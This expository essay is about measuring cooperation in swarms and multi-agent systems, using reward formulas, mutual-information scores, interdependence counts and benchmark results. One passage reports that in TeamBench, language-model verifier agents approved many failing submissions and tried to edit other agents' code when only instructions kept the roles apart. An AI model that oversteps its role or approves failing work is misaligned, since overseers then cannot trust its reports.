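# Measuring emergent cooperation in swarms that were given no cooperative goal

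## What counts as cooperation when no agent was told to cooperate

A swarm is a large group of robots, animals or software agents that each act on what they can sense nearby, without a central controller. Engineers build robot swarms for jobs such as searching an area or gathering objects. They often use learning or simulated evolution to find the robots' behaviour instead of writing every rule by hand. Both methods maximise a quantity called the objective function. Researchers call this quantity a reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error using numerical feedback, and fitness in simulated evolution. The task reward is the part that scores the job itself, such as the amount of food collected.

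Suppose twenty robots collect food items and carry them to a nest with one narrow entrance. Each robot earns a point only for items it delivers itself. After training, robots that arrive with food stop short of the entrance, let others out and then go in, and the nest fills faster than before. The robots seem to help one another, although their reward has no term for helping. What measurement would show whether they do?

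The total food a swarm brings to its nest may rise because the robots cooperate, but it would also rise if each robot became better at finding food. Counting how often robots give way to each other has a similar problem, because a robot may give way only to avoid a collision itself. The choice of measure depends on what counts as help and on what the robots were already rewarded for.

Watching the robots more closely would not remove the difficulty. The queue at the entrance is an example of emergence, a property of the whole that arises from interactions among the parts. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) argue that an observer cannot classify such a pattern without knowing how the parts work inside. Their example is six dots that circle a point at constant speed. The dots may be six points on one merry-go-round, six objects on fixed paths, or six robots,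 each turning one way when it sees another robot and the other way when it doesn't. The recorded paths are identical in all three cases, but only the robots are a swarm by their criteria.

### Four kinds of objective

A designer can pay a foraging robot in four different ways.

| Objective | What raises one robot's score |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | Any item that any robot delivers |
| Aligned individual reward | Its own working time, less an estimate of the time it costs its neighbours |
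| Own reward | Only the items it delivers itself |
| Task-free objective | Something unrelated to food, such as correct predictions of its own next sensor readings |

Shared reward is standard in what *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls team-based learning. Every agent receives the same reward, so the cooperative goal is there from the start. The drawback is that the reward doesn't show which agents earned it. If one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same signal.

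A further problem for swarms is that a robot in the field cannot see how much food has reached the nest. Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, uses time instead, which every robot can measure. Each robot alternates between avoidance time $C$, when it is resolving a near-collision, and working time $P$, when it does its own task. Its contribution is $\beta P - \alpha C$, where $\beta$ is the value of a second of work and $\alpha$ is the loss from a second of avoidance. Kaminka assumes that the group's result is the sum of these contributions.

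If each robot simply maximises its own contribution, things go wrong at the nest entrance. Robots coming in ought to back off and let others out, but backing off costs them time, so they push forward. Kaminka's remedy is to pay each robot the difference it makes: the group's result with the robot present, minus an estimate of the result without it. The estimate rests on the assumption that, without this robot, the conflict would not have happened and the others would have worked straight through. With equal $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all robots, the subtraction leaves

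$$\Delta_i = \beta P_i - \alpha C_i - \sum_{j \neq i} (\alpha + \beta)\, C_j$$

so that robot $i$ pays for every second its neighbours lose.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and let the encounter and the work after it last ten seconds. If the incoming robot pushes, it loses one second and the outgoing robot loses eight. Their contributions are $9 - 1 = 8$ and $2 - 8 = -6$, a total of 2. If the incoming robot backs off, it loses three seconds and the outgoing robot loses one. Their contributions are then 4 and 8, a total of 12. The incoming robot's own contribution is higher if it pushes (8 against 4). Under the aligned reward, it earns $8 - 16 = -8$ for pushing and $4 - 2 = 2$ for backing off. The ten-point advantage of backing off equals the improvement in the group's total.

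Real robots cannot apply this formula directly because they cannot measure how much time their neighbours lose. Instead, each robot counts the robots it senses nearby and uses its own average avoidance time in place of theirs. This substitution is weak because a robot that always pushes through and seldom loses time will conclude that its neighbours lose little either. Kaminka acknowledges that it has no formal basis, and knows of no proof that robots learning separately on this reward will reach the best result for the group. But over fifteen years of experiments with real and simulated robots, swarms that learned in this framework did better than hand-tuned collision avoidance, and versions that penalised robots for delaying others beat earlier ones that did not. When the underlying foraging routine was ineffective, however, robots sometimes learned to move about doing essentially nothing.

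No robot in such a swarm receives the group's score, but the designer derived the robots' reward formula from that score. So when these robots give way at the entrance, they are doing what they are rewarded for.

An agent rewarded only for its own results has not been told to cooperate. In *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (2023), a simulation study from the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, prey receive −1 when a predator catches them and predators receive +1 for a catch. The prey learned to flock and swirl, although nothing in the reward concerned staying together. Something similar can happen with a task-free objective. A robot that scores for predicting its own sensor readings can do well by keeping its surroundings steady, perhaps by standing still among others. If this helps the others, the help is a side effect, because the objective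 does not reward it.

### Matching, coordination and by-product benefit

Several weaker behaviours can pass for cooperation, the weakest being matching, where agents merely act alike. Vega and Nowzari give the example of the Chicago Ducky Derby, in which more than 75,000 rubber ducks are sent down a river each year and clearly flock without any agency. The ducks move alike because the same river carries them all, and foragers that all steer towards the same lamp would also match because of a common cause outside the group.

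*Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines coordination as one agent's behaviour being informed by another's. Roboticists often require more. Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, reserve the word for robots that exchange information in pursuit of a shared goal, though they note that much of their field uses "coordination" and "cooperation" interchangeably. The broader 2019 definition suits measurement better because it leaves open whether any agent benefits. For example, two robots that meet in a doorway and keep sidestepping in the same direction are responding to each other, but both lose time.

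By-product benefit is a gain to others from something an agent would do anyway for its own sake. In the standard example, from *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007), an elephant benefits a dung beetle by producing dung, but nobody would say the elephant is cooperating with the beetle. Flocks can work the same way. An animal that joins one lowers its own risk from predators and, incidentally, its neighbours' risk too, which *Game theory in biology* classifies as by-product mutualism. The flocking of the prey in the simulation may be no more than this, since each had a reason to avoid capture but no reason to care whether others did.

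### Two definitions of cooperation

West and colleagues count a behaviour as cooperation only if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. They give the example of two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste. Both species gain, but this becomes cooperation only if, say, species A evolves to produce more waste because a better-fed B gives more back. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, restate the definition for microbiologists almost unchanged.

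Training can take the place of selection here. The question is then whether the foragers would have learned to give way if it hadn't benefited the other robot. One could test this by retraining them with the outgoing robots replaced by trolleys that gain nothing from a clear entrance and never help in return. If the foragers still learn to give way, the behaviour was a way to avoid collisions, and the help was a by-product.

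Robots that each pursue their own reward can pass such a test if the benefit comes back to them, as it does for the bacteria. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) gives an example with learning agents that played games in which their interests partly conflicted. The agents trained against a varied set of partners and learned to adapt to whichever partner they met within a single run, without further training. This left each agent open to pressure from the other, and the mutual pressure pushed both towards cooperating. The paper connects this to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, which also adapt to the input they are given and learn from very diverse data. Developers now run such models as agents in large teams, so cooperation that nobody specified is a practical matter for them, whether or not they want it.

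Engineers more often define cooperation by its result. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) treats collaboration as coordination that enhances performance. Under an older definition for robots, given by Cao, Fukunaga and Kahng in *Cooperative Mobile Robotics* (1997), a group cooperates on a task if some underlying mechanism raises the system's total utility above what naive collective behaviour would achieve. Whether a group cooperates then depends on which behaviour is taken as naive. Cao and colleagues doubt that foraging robots cooperate if they respond only to traces that earlier activity has left in the environment, since this simple method is itself the naive behaviour.

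The biologists' evolutionary definition and the engineers' outcome definition can classify the same foragers in opposite ways. If the robots give way only because collisions cut into their own foraging time, the entrance clears and the nest's total rises, so they cooperate by the outcome definition but not by the evolutionary one. Suppose instead that two of the twenty robots have learned to hold the entrance for each other, each because the other will do the same later. Each yields because yielding benefits its partner, so the pair cooperates by the evolutionary definition. But if their manoeuvres keep the other eighteen robots waiting, the total falls, and the pair does not cooperate by the outcome definition.

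A third tradition defines cooperation by intention. *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997) reports a panel on which Norman, a co-author, argued that agents cooperate only if they intend to act together. Norman's example is a lorry that moves to the inside lane as a car comes up behind. The car's driver thinks this considerate, but the lorry driver may only be heading for the next exit. The example is a sound warning against judging by appearances, but the definition is little use for the foragers. Robots rewarded individually have no common purpose to intend, so by this definition they cannot be cooperating, whatever they do. Karam and colleagues, who also define cooperation by intention, concede that intention is open to wide interpretation when the agents are machines.

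### Putting a number on dependence

Most scores for coordination start from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

An agent that goes left or right with equal chance has an entropy of 1 bit; one that always goes left has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another:

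$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

Here $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. If two agents choose left or right at random but always match, the pair has two equally likely outcomes, left-left and right-right, so its entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. If they choose independently, there are four equally likely outcomes, so the pair's entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. Agents that match nine times out of ten have about 0.53 bits of mutual information.

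If two agents each go left or right equally often, the mutual information between their choices is 1 bit when they always match and also when they always do the opposite, because knowing one choice fixes the other. Agents that both go left every time score 0, even though they match perfectly, because neither choice was in doubt. Two robots that follow the same flickering lamp score a full bit without sensing each other. The score also doesn't measure benefit, so robots that always pick the same side of a corridor and crash score as high as robots that always pick opposite sides and pass. Scoring one pair at a time can also miss synergy, which is information that several agents carry only jointly.

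The measurements above are made on a finished swarm and don't change the robots. Some researchers go further and train on the score. *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018) proposes that designers put a measure of coordination directly into the loss, the quantity that learning minimises, instead of leaving coordination to emerge from the task. That may well produce better teams, but because the agents' objective now includes coordination, a high score is no longer evidence that they developed it without being told to. A high score may not indicate useful behaviour either. If the measure is mutual information, two foragers can earn the full bit by swerving left and right together at random without collecting any food.

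## What group performance shows, and what to count alongside it

Researchers who train agents to work together usually judge them by how well the group does its task. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) covers papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn at once. Half of those papers report win rate, 31.3% report return (the reward summed over one run of the task), and 14.6% report reward. In 19 of the 29 test environments, researchers had used only one type of metric.

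A group's score is evidence of cooperation when no member could do the job alone. If a box too heavy for one robot moves, at least two robots pushed it. But a foraging robot can carry food by itself, so twenty robots could fill a nest without responding to one another. A high score can mislead even when the job seems to require teamwork. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) trained three slow predators on a shared reward to catch a faster prey. The predators scored highly with almost no detectable influence on one another.

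### One agent alone, many independent agents, and one agent fewer

A group's total is more informative when compared with a baseline. The obvious baseline is one agent doing the job alone. Another is the same number of agents in the same place, each behaving as it would if the others weren't there. Researchers can also remove one member and see how much the total changes.

These baselines can disagree. For example, in two hypothetical arenas, a robot working alone delivers 10 items an hour, so twenty robots, each alone in its own arena, would deliver 200 an hour.

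The first arena has a narrow nest entrance. When twenty robots ignore one another, they jam it and deliver 80 items. After training on their own rewards, they let each other out and deliver 140. Each robot lets others out because they later do the same for it. The robots earn less than they would alone, but they still cooperate by both the evolutionary and the outcome definitions.

The second arena has a wide entrance, but leaves cover the food. A robot looking for food sweeps leaves aside and uncovers items for the next robot. Twenty robots deliver 240 items, and they would deliver just as many if they couldn't sense one another. That is 40 more than their combined total would be if each worked alone, and the extra items are a by-product benefit.

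| Items per hour | Narrow entrance | Food under leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty robots, each in its own arena | 200 | 200 |
| Twenty together, ignoring one another | 80 | 240 |
| The trained swarm | 140 | 240 |
| The trained swarm with one robot removed | 142 | 226 |

The solo baseline misclassifies both arenas, and so does the removal test. Removing a cooperating robot raises the total by 2, because the entrance is less crowded, while removing one that doesn't cooperate lowers it by 14. Only the independent baseline classifies both arenas correctly, and even that depends on the explanation assumed for the first. Robots that gave way only to avoid their own collisions could also raise the total from 80 to 140, and only the retraining test with trolleys would distinguish the two explanations.

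In practice, groups sometimes do worse than one member working alone. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, built on language models, a different feature each to add to the same software. Each agent's instructions named its own feature, but the benchmark tested the merged code, so the pair succeeded or failed together. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing both features. In rare runs, though, the agents divided up roles and negotiated over who would change what. The deficit can also depend on how the team is organised. *Relic* (2026) reports that, on 47 of these tasks, one agent running Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26, the standard pair completed 13, and a pair with a different team organisation completed 28.

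A solo baseline is only fair if the lone agent gets the same resources as the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore held prompts, tools and computing budget equal across 260 configurations of language-model agents, all with a joint task. Compared with one agent, the best result was a gain of 80.8%, on financial analysis under a central coordinator, and the worst was a loss of 70.0%, on step-by-step planning by agents that worked independently. So there is no general answer to whether a group beats one agent, and a benchmark made of tasks that divide easily will overstate how well teams do in general.

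*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also tests removal, using teams of language models. It split each job between a planner that reads the requirements, an executor that does the work and a verifier that approves it, then re-ran the teams without one of the roles. Removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, which makes sense because verifiers had approved 49% of the submissions that failed an automatic check. The full team beat a single agent by only 0.5 points on average, but it gained 15.7 points on the tasks where single agents did worst and lost 6.8 to 10.1 points on the easier ones. The experiment also shows that it can be hard to tell from a pass rate who did what. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 3.6 times as often when only the instructions kept the roles apart as when the operating system enforced the separation, yet the pass rates were statistically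 indistinguishable.

### The difference reward

Removal can also be a calculation. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, wanted to give each agent in a network an individual reward that would serve the whole network. Their answer, now usually called the difference reward, is the quantity that Kaminka's foraging reward estimates, the group's score less its score without one agent:

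$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $z$ is the record of everything the agents did, $G$ is the group's score for that record, and $z_{-i}$ is the same record with agent $i$'s part set to zero. (In the full version, the designer also removes whatever the agent's action went on to affect.) Agent $i$ cannot change $G(z_{-i})$, so any change in its behaviour that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer called $D_i$ the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees the world as it would be without him. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* treats it as one case of a wider family, in which the designer may subtract any quantity that the agent's own action does not affect.

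As at the nest entrance, rewarding each agent only for its own score can hurt the group, even when the group's score is the sum of the agents' scores. In Wolpert and Tumer's road network, six drivers split evenly between two routes each have a travel cost of 83. When a shortcut is added between the routes, each driver chooses the path with the lowest cost to them. Two drivers end up on each of the three possible paths, and every driver's travel cost rises to 92.

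Removing a driver shows where the extra cost comes from. On Wolpert and Tumer's cost figures, if one of the two drivers on the shortcut is removed and the other five stay on their roads, the total falls from 552 to 399. That driver therefore adds 153 to the total, of which 92 is the driver's own cost and 61 falls on the others. In any group whose score is the sum of its members' scores, subtracting an agent's own score from its difference reward gives its effect on everybody else. In the leafy arena, a robot delivers 12 items and removing it lowers the swarm's total by 14, so it adds 2 to the other robots' deliveries.

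That number is useful, but it doesn't separate cooperation from side effects, since the leaf-sweeping robot gets credit for help it never learned to give. It also misses help that another member could have given. If either of two robots could hold a door open, removing one changes nothing, and both score zero. The calculation also assumes that the other members would behave the same way, but the five remaining drivers would probably change routes once the sixth had gone. Wolpert and Tumer count this assumption as a strength because the designer needs no model of how the others would react. But anyone who wants to know what a member contributes to a swarm that adapts has reason to remove that member and run the swarm again.

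### Four social outcomes

A total also hides how the group got it and who received it. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argue that no single number can track agents whose interests partly conflict. Their agents each earn their own reward by picking apples, which grow back faster when more apples are left nearby. An agent can also hit another with a beam that removes it from the game for 25 steps. They score a group in four ways, each averaged over runs:

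$$U = \frac{\sum_i R^i}{T} \qquad\qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i \qquad\qquad P = \frac{NT - \sum_i \sum_t I^i_t}{T}$$

A run has $N$ agents and $T$ time steps, and agent $i$ earns a total reward of $R^i$. Utility $U$, the usual task score, is the group's total reward per time step.

Equality $E$ compares the earnings of every pair of agents. If four agents earn 10 apples each, $E$ is 1. If one takes all 40, $E$ is 0.25, although the total is the same. $E$ would also be below 1 for a robot swarm in which three members earn the whole total while the rest wait outside.

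Sustainability $S$ uses $t^i$, the average step at which agent $i$ collects its apples. In a run of 1,000 steps, agents that harvest steadily score about 500, while agents that strip the field in the first 200 steps score about 100, even if they picked many apples.

For peace $P$, the quantity $I^i_t$ is 1 when agent $i$ is out of the game and 0 otherwise, so $P$ is the average number of agents still in play. The measures can move in opposite directions. In the commons game, utility and sustainability recovered while peace fell because the agents were removing their rivals.

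Utility, equality, sustainability and peace all measure a group's results, so a group can score well on them without its agents interacting. For example, twelve agents would score well on all four if each picked apples at a sensible pace in its own fenced orchard.

### Counting who uses whose work

Finding out whether agents rely on one another requires looking at what they do. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) count how often one agent's action makes another's possible. They borrow a notation from automated planning in which every action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it) and effects (facts it makes true). If one agent's action has an effect that another agent's later action needs, the two actions form an interdependence.

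To exclude pairs that aren't useful, they call such a pair of actions a constructive interdependence only if it meets two conditions. The object that changed hands must end up in the finished product. The giver must also not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, the other picks it up and drops it in the pot, and the soup reaches a customer.

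The kitchen is from Overcooked, a video game that is now a standard test for agents that must work with unfamiliar partners. Two players fetch onions, cook three at a time, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. Biswas and colleagues used two layouts. In one, a barrier forces the players to pass things across. In the other, either player can do the whole job alone, though passing onions over the counter is faster. They tested four published agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, all trained on the shared reward with a varied set of simulated partners.

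The agents first played the optional layout with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter. COLE's team earned a reward of 36 and had 0.60 constructive interdependencies per run. A pair in which both agents followed the passing strategy had 4.4. COLE ignored 89% of its partner's attempts and MEP ignored 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and earned nothing.

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with the agents.

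| Agent | Reward, passing optional | Constructive count | Human attempts ignored | Reward, passing forced | Constructive count | Human attempts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Across teams, reward and constructive interdependence correlated strongly where passing was forced ($r = 0.81$) and weakly where it was optional ($r = 0.19$). Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a fair stand-in for cooperation only where passing is forced. In that condition every soup requires a fixed number of handovers, and the table shows an interdependence count of almost exactly a fifth of the reward for every agent. This suggests that the correlation is strong because the two measures are nearly the same quantity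 in different units. The count adds information only where passing was optional, and there it shows that an agent could earn a good reward while leaving its partner's onions on the counter.

The human players didn't quite notice this. When asked whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, they gave an average rating of 3.33 out of 5 in the optional layout, slightly but significantly above neutral. Newer systems may behave differently. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that coding agents set the best scores yet with unfamiliar partners on Overcooked V2, a revised version of the game. Those scores are returns, so they don't show whether the agents pick up the onions.

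Biswas and colleagues also tried rewarding interdependence directly. They retrained FCP, MEP and HSP for 5 million steps each on the task reward plus a teaming reward, equal to 0.3 times the constructive count. The count rose throughout training, whereas it hardly changed in agents trained on the task reward alone, and task performance stayed about the same. They call the experiment preliminary, but it does show that the agents could learn to rely on each other with little loss in task performance, and that the shared reward had not encouraged them to do so.

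### Counting conflicts and reading logs

The onion count looks for help. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, also count the ways in which agents get in each other's way. Their process-aware evaluation, again for agents with a shared reward, asks about four things:

- interference and redundancy, such as two agents choosing the same task
- coordinated task completion, such as joint actions that succeed
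- participation and division of labour
- coordination efficiency, meaning the delay and idleness that teamwork costs

In Cardei and colleagues' main test, agents on a grid choose tasks, travel to them and carry them out. If several choose the same task, the nearest keeps it and the others lose a turn. Of the 276 pairs of learning methods compared, 121 had returns that differed by no more than 1%. In 31 of these, one method produced at least twice as many conflicts as the other, and in 38 it produced at least twice as many lost turns. Cardei and colleagues then penalized agents for losing a conflict. As in the kitchen, the way agents worked together changed with little effect on the usual score. Conflict rates fell by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8% for the three methods they retrained, while task return changed by less than 0.4%.

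The counts also need a task score beside them. In a simulated warehouse, robots trained with one method had 0.16% of their movements blocked, against 2.27% for robots trained with another. But the first group made only 0.12 deliveries per run, against 2.7 for the second, so its low blocking rate was mainly due to how little work it did rather than good teamwork.

Both methods assume a task with a goal or a score. *Teams Without Teams* (Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien, 2026) uses only activity logs, which must record who did what, when, to which object, and which earlier contribution each action built on. The interdependence share is the fraction of actions that build on somebody else's contribution. Reciprocity is the fraction of pairs in which both people have built on each other's work, among pairs in which at least one has.

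Suppose Ann starts a page, Ben edits it, Ann edits it again, and Cem then makes two edits in a row. Three of the five actions build on someone else's, so the share is 0.6. Ann and Ben have each built on the other's work, but Cem has built on Ann's and she hasn't built on his. One of the two linked pairs is mutual, so reciprocity is 0.5.

Baillie-Dawe and colleagues applied this to people, using the edit histories of 52,437 medical articles on English Wikipedia. The articles had more than 10 million edits, and no designer rewarded the editors. Between about 24% and 36% of edits built on another editor's, depending on how busy the article was. Rapid responses varied much more, from about 10% of edits in moderately busy months to about 45% in the busiest, so the two scores measure different things. The first score is weak because it counts an edit as building on another editor's whenever the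 previous version of the page was someone else's. Ten editors who took turns at random and never read each other's work would score about 90%. Baillie-Dawe and colleagues say they have not yet checked the scores against independent measures of teamwork.

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) turned logs of 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents, each team with a joint task, into networks of messages and of files written and read. Teams that passed the same tests could differ severalfold in how much they communicated, but more communication did not always mean better teamwork. When eight agents shared a job with only four parts, the four with nothing to do sent 62% of the messages. On another task, the teams in all ten runs discussed whether to round a figure at each step or at the end, but they never settled it, and every run failed.

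### The designer's choice of events

One objection to this method is that somebody has to decide what counts as an event, so the answer depends on the designer. Biswas and colleagues run into this problem when they extend their method to a rescue team. A nurse hands a medical kit to a colleague to free her hands, then takes it back and uses it on a victim. Because the kit returns to the nurse, their definition excludes the handover, even though it plainly helped. They fix this by giving the kit an extra label, "passed-temporarily", so that its state counts as different, but this works only because somebody already knew that the handover ought to count.

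The kitchen figures from Biswas and colleagues allow a rough test of how much the choice of definition matters. When each agent played with a copy of itself in the optional layout, COLE and HSP both earned 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP only 1.8. They also report the interdependencies that failed their two conditions, 6.6 for COLE and 12.3 for HSP. Counting every handover gives totals of 16.8 and 14.1, which removes most of the gap. The results with the scripted partner change less. Even when every handover is counted, COLE and MEP reach no more than about half of what a cooperative pair achieves, and HSP and FCP stay close to zero. So the finding that these agents largely ignore a willing partner holds under either definition, but the contrast between COLE and HSP depends heavily on which handovers one considers useful.

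Cardei and colleagues accept that choosing the events takes judgment, and Destefanis and Aste point out that their logs miss any file an agent opens through the command line. These limits don't make the counts arbitrary, since a researcher can fix the list of events before looking at the results, publish the rejected events along with the accepted ones, and check which conclusions hold under a different list. It is harder to count help that nobody thought to list. For example, a robot that stops short of the nest entrance may help others leave without handing them anything. If the designer has written "entrance clear" as a precondition for leaving the nest, the method can count the robot's waiting as help. Otherwise, the count for the whole swarm may be zero, however much food the robots bring in.

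## Scoring how far agents' actions depend on one another

Counting who uses whose work misses any help that nobody thought to list. Mutual information between agents' actions needs no list of helpful events. A researcher records what each agent is doing at every moment, tallies how often each pair of actions occurs together, and works out how many bits one agent's action reveals about the other's. Rearranging the earlier formula shows what a high score requires:

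$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once you know $Y$. The score is high only if one agent takes many different actions and knowing the other's actions removes most of the uncertainty about them.

The researcher still has to decide which actions to tell apart. Suppose one robot is always moving and spends 5% of its time leaving the nest, while a second robot waits during exactly those seconds and drives the rest of the time. If the record shows only whether each robot is moving, the first robot's record never changes and the score is 0. If the record also shows when a robot is leaving the nest, the score is 0.29 bits. This is the highest score possible here, because the second robot waits so rarely that its actions have only 0.29 bits of entropy. Researchers therefore often divide the score by the entropy, which gives the share of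 one agent's uncertainty that the other agent's actions remove, here 100%.

### Three robots scored on dependence (2008)

Researchers who evolve robot controllers usually write a new fitness function for each kind of teamwork they want. Sperati, Trianni and Nolfi (2008), in *Evolving coordinated group behaviours through maximisation of mean mutual information*, looked for one that would work for any task. They evolved controllers for groups of three robots that could explore their surroundings with sensors and communicate with one another, using a task-free objective that scored the three robots as a group.

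Sperati and colleagues smoothed each robot's motor signals over time and sorted them into 25 motor states. A group's fitness was the average mutual information over the three pairs of robots, multiplied by a collision penalty:

$$F = C \times \frac{I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_3) + I(X_2;X_3)}{3}$$

Here $X_i$ is the motor state of robot $i$, and $C$ is a factor that falls when robots collide.

Robots that stand still score 0 because there is nothing to predict. Robots that wander independently also score 0 because one robot's movements don't help predict another's. Robots that switch in step between two motor states, spending equal time in each, score 1 bit, and with four states they score 2 bits. The maximum average score is $\log_2 25$, about 4.64 bits. To reach it, each robot would have to use all 25 states equally often, and any robot's state would have to determine the states of the other two.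 The objective therefore favours groups whose robots move in varied ways but remain predictable from one another's movements.

In two experiments by Sperati and colleagues, a simple evolutionary process was enough to produce coordinated behaviour. In the best run, the three robots performed a circling dance. This is good evidence that a dependence score can produce organised group behaviour without a specified task. It is weaker evidence of cooperation, because the dance benefits nobody and so meets neither the evolutionary nor the outcome definition.

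The dance also reflects its designers' taste as well as the mathematics. The collision penalty has nothing to do with information. Two robots jammed together can push each other around, which would tie their movements closely, but the designers did not want that kind of dependence. Smoothing the motor signals is a preference too, because it discounts rapid twitching in favor of slower movements. The designers also chose to measure the wheels, so communication between the robots raised the score only if it affected how they moved. These are sensible choices for anyone who wants watchable, undamaged robots, but a different penalty or set of motor states might have produced something else.

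### Apple pickers with a dependence bonus (2020)

Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, added mutual information to a task reward. They used a version of the commons game described earlier, in which agents pick apples that grow back and can knock rivals out with a beam. Each of their 10 agents received an own reward of 1 point for every apple it picked. A picked apple had a 10% chance of returning at each step if more than four apples remained around it, a 1% chance if one or two remained, and no chance if none did. An agent that strips a patch therefore gains immediately but leaves everyone with fewer apples later.

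Cuervo and Alzate thought that highly correlated actions are a feature of cooperative systems, so they paid agents for correlation. Each agent minimised

$$L_{\text{PPO}} - 0.1 \times I$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the loss of a standard reinforcement-learning method, proximal policy optimisation, and $I$ is an estimate of the mutual information between the agent's action and what its neighbours did. The baseline agents were identical except that the 0.1 was 0. An earlier approach had paid agents for their causal influence on others, but it needed a model of the whole population. Cuervo and Alzate's agents needed only what each could see, a square of nine by nine cells.

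The estimate uses several neural networks. The first compresses the agent's view into a short code, and the second extracts the part of the code that concerns other agents. The third predicts that part at the next step from the agent's situation and action. Averaging this prediction over all eight possible actions gives the neighbours' expected behaviour regardless of what the agent does. The estimate is higher when a final network is better at distinguishing the neighbours' real next step from this average, given the agent's action probabilities.

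The prediction already accounts for anything that both the agent and its neighbours can see, such as a rich patch of apples, so its effect should largely cancel out in this comparison. But if the predictor is poor, the final network can tell real steps from predicted ones by the errors in the predictions, and the estimate may rise even though the agents are not affecting one another. Cuervo and Alzate did not test for this.

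Each version ran 30 times, for 10 million steps per run. The table gives averages over the runs, with the baseline's starting values for comparison. Utility is the number of apples per agent over 1,000 steps, peace is the share of time that agents spent in play, and the fourth row is the average number of apples left growing.

| | Baseline, start | Baseline, end | With bonus, end |
|---|---|---|---|
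| Utility | 93.3 | 211.8 | 293.4 |
| Equality | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Peace | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Apples left growing | 135.6 | 84.5 | 98.5 |
| Cooperation index | 0.017 | 3.0 | 14.5 |

The baseline agents and the agents with the bonus behaved alike for roughly the first 2.7 million steps. Both learned to pick apples faster until they were picking them faster than they regrew, the harvest fell, and the agents began to shoot one another. After that, the baseline agents kept shooting, while the agents with the bonus became more peaceful and shared the apples more evenly.

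### An index that contains its own training objective

The last row of the table is Cuervo and Alzate's own measure. They define cooperation as a property of coordinated actions that causes the system to perform better, and they score it as dependence times performance:

$$\psi = \frac{\bar{I}}{\bar{H}} \times U$$

Here $\bar{I}$ is the average estimated mutual information, $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the agents' policies, and $U$ is utility. As in the nest example, dividing by $\bar{H}$ keeps agents from scoring higher just because their policies are unpredictable.

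The bonus raised the cooperation index from 3.0 to 14.5, a factor of 4.8. Utility rose from 211.8 to 293.4, a factor of 1.4. Dividing the index by utility gives the dependence part, which rose from 0.014 to 0.049, a factor of 3.5. Most of the rise in the index therefore came from dependence, though the split is approximate because the factors come from averages over 30 runs, and the average of a product is not exactly the product of the averages.

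The agents were trained to raise both parts of the index, since utility is the average of the rewards they were trained to maximise and the bonus rewarded mutual information. A rise in the index therefore shows that training worked as designed, which is weak evidence of anything further. A rise in dependence could even hide a fall in the number of apples picked. With a 3.5-fold rise in dependence, the index would have matched the baseline's 3.0 even if each agent had picked only 61 apples, fewer than the 93 that agents picked before training.

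The baseline agents received no bonus, yet their cooperation index rose about 176-fold during training, from 0.017 to 3.0, while their harvest only a little more than doubled. They also shot each other much more often, and peace fell from 0.77 to 0.51. They probably depended on one another more because they were fighting. An agent that dodges a beam or waits for a rival to turn away is responding closely to someone else, which raises mutual information just as cooperating would.

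The formula also leaves out part of Cuervo and Alzate's definition, which requires coordination to *cause* the better performance. A product shows only that both were present. If ten agents picked apples independently while turning left and right in unison, the index would still count this as cooperation.

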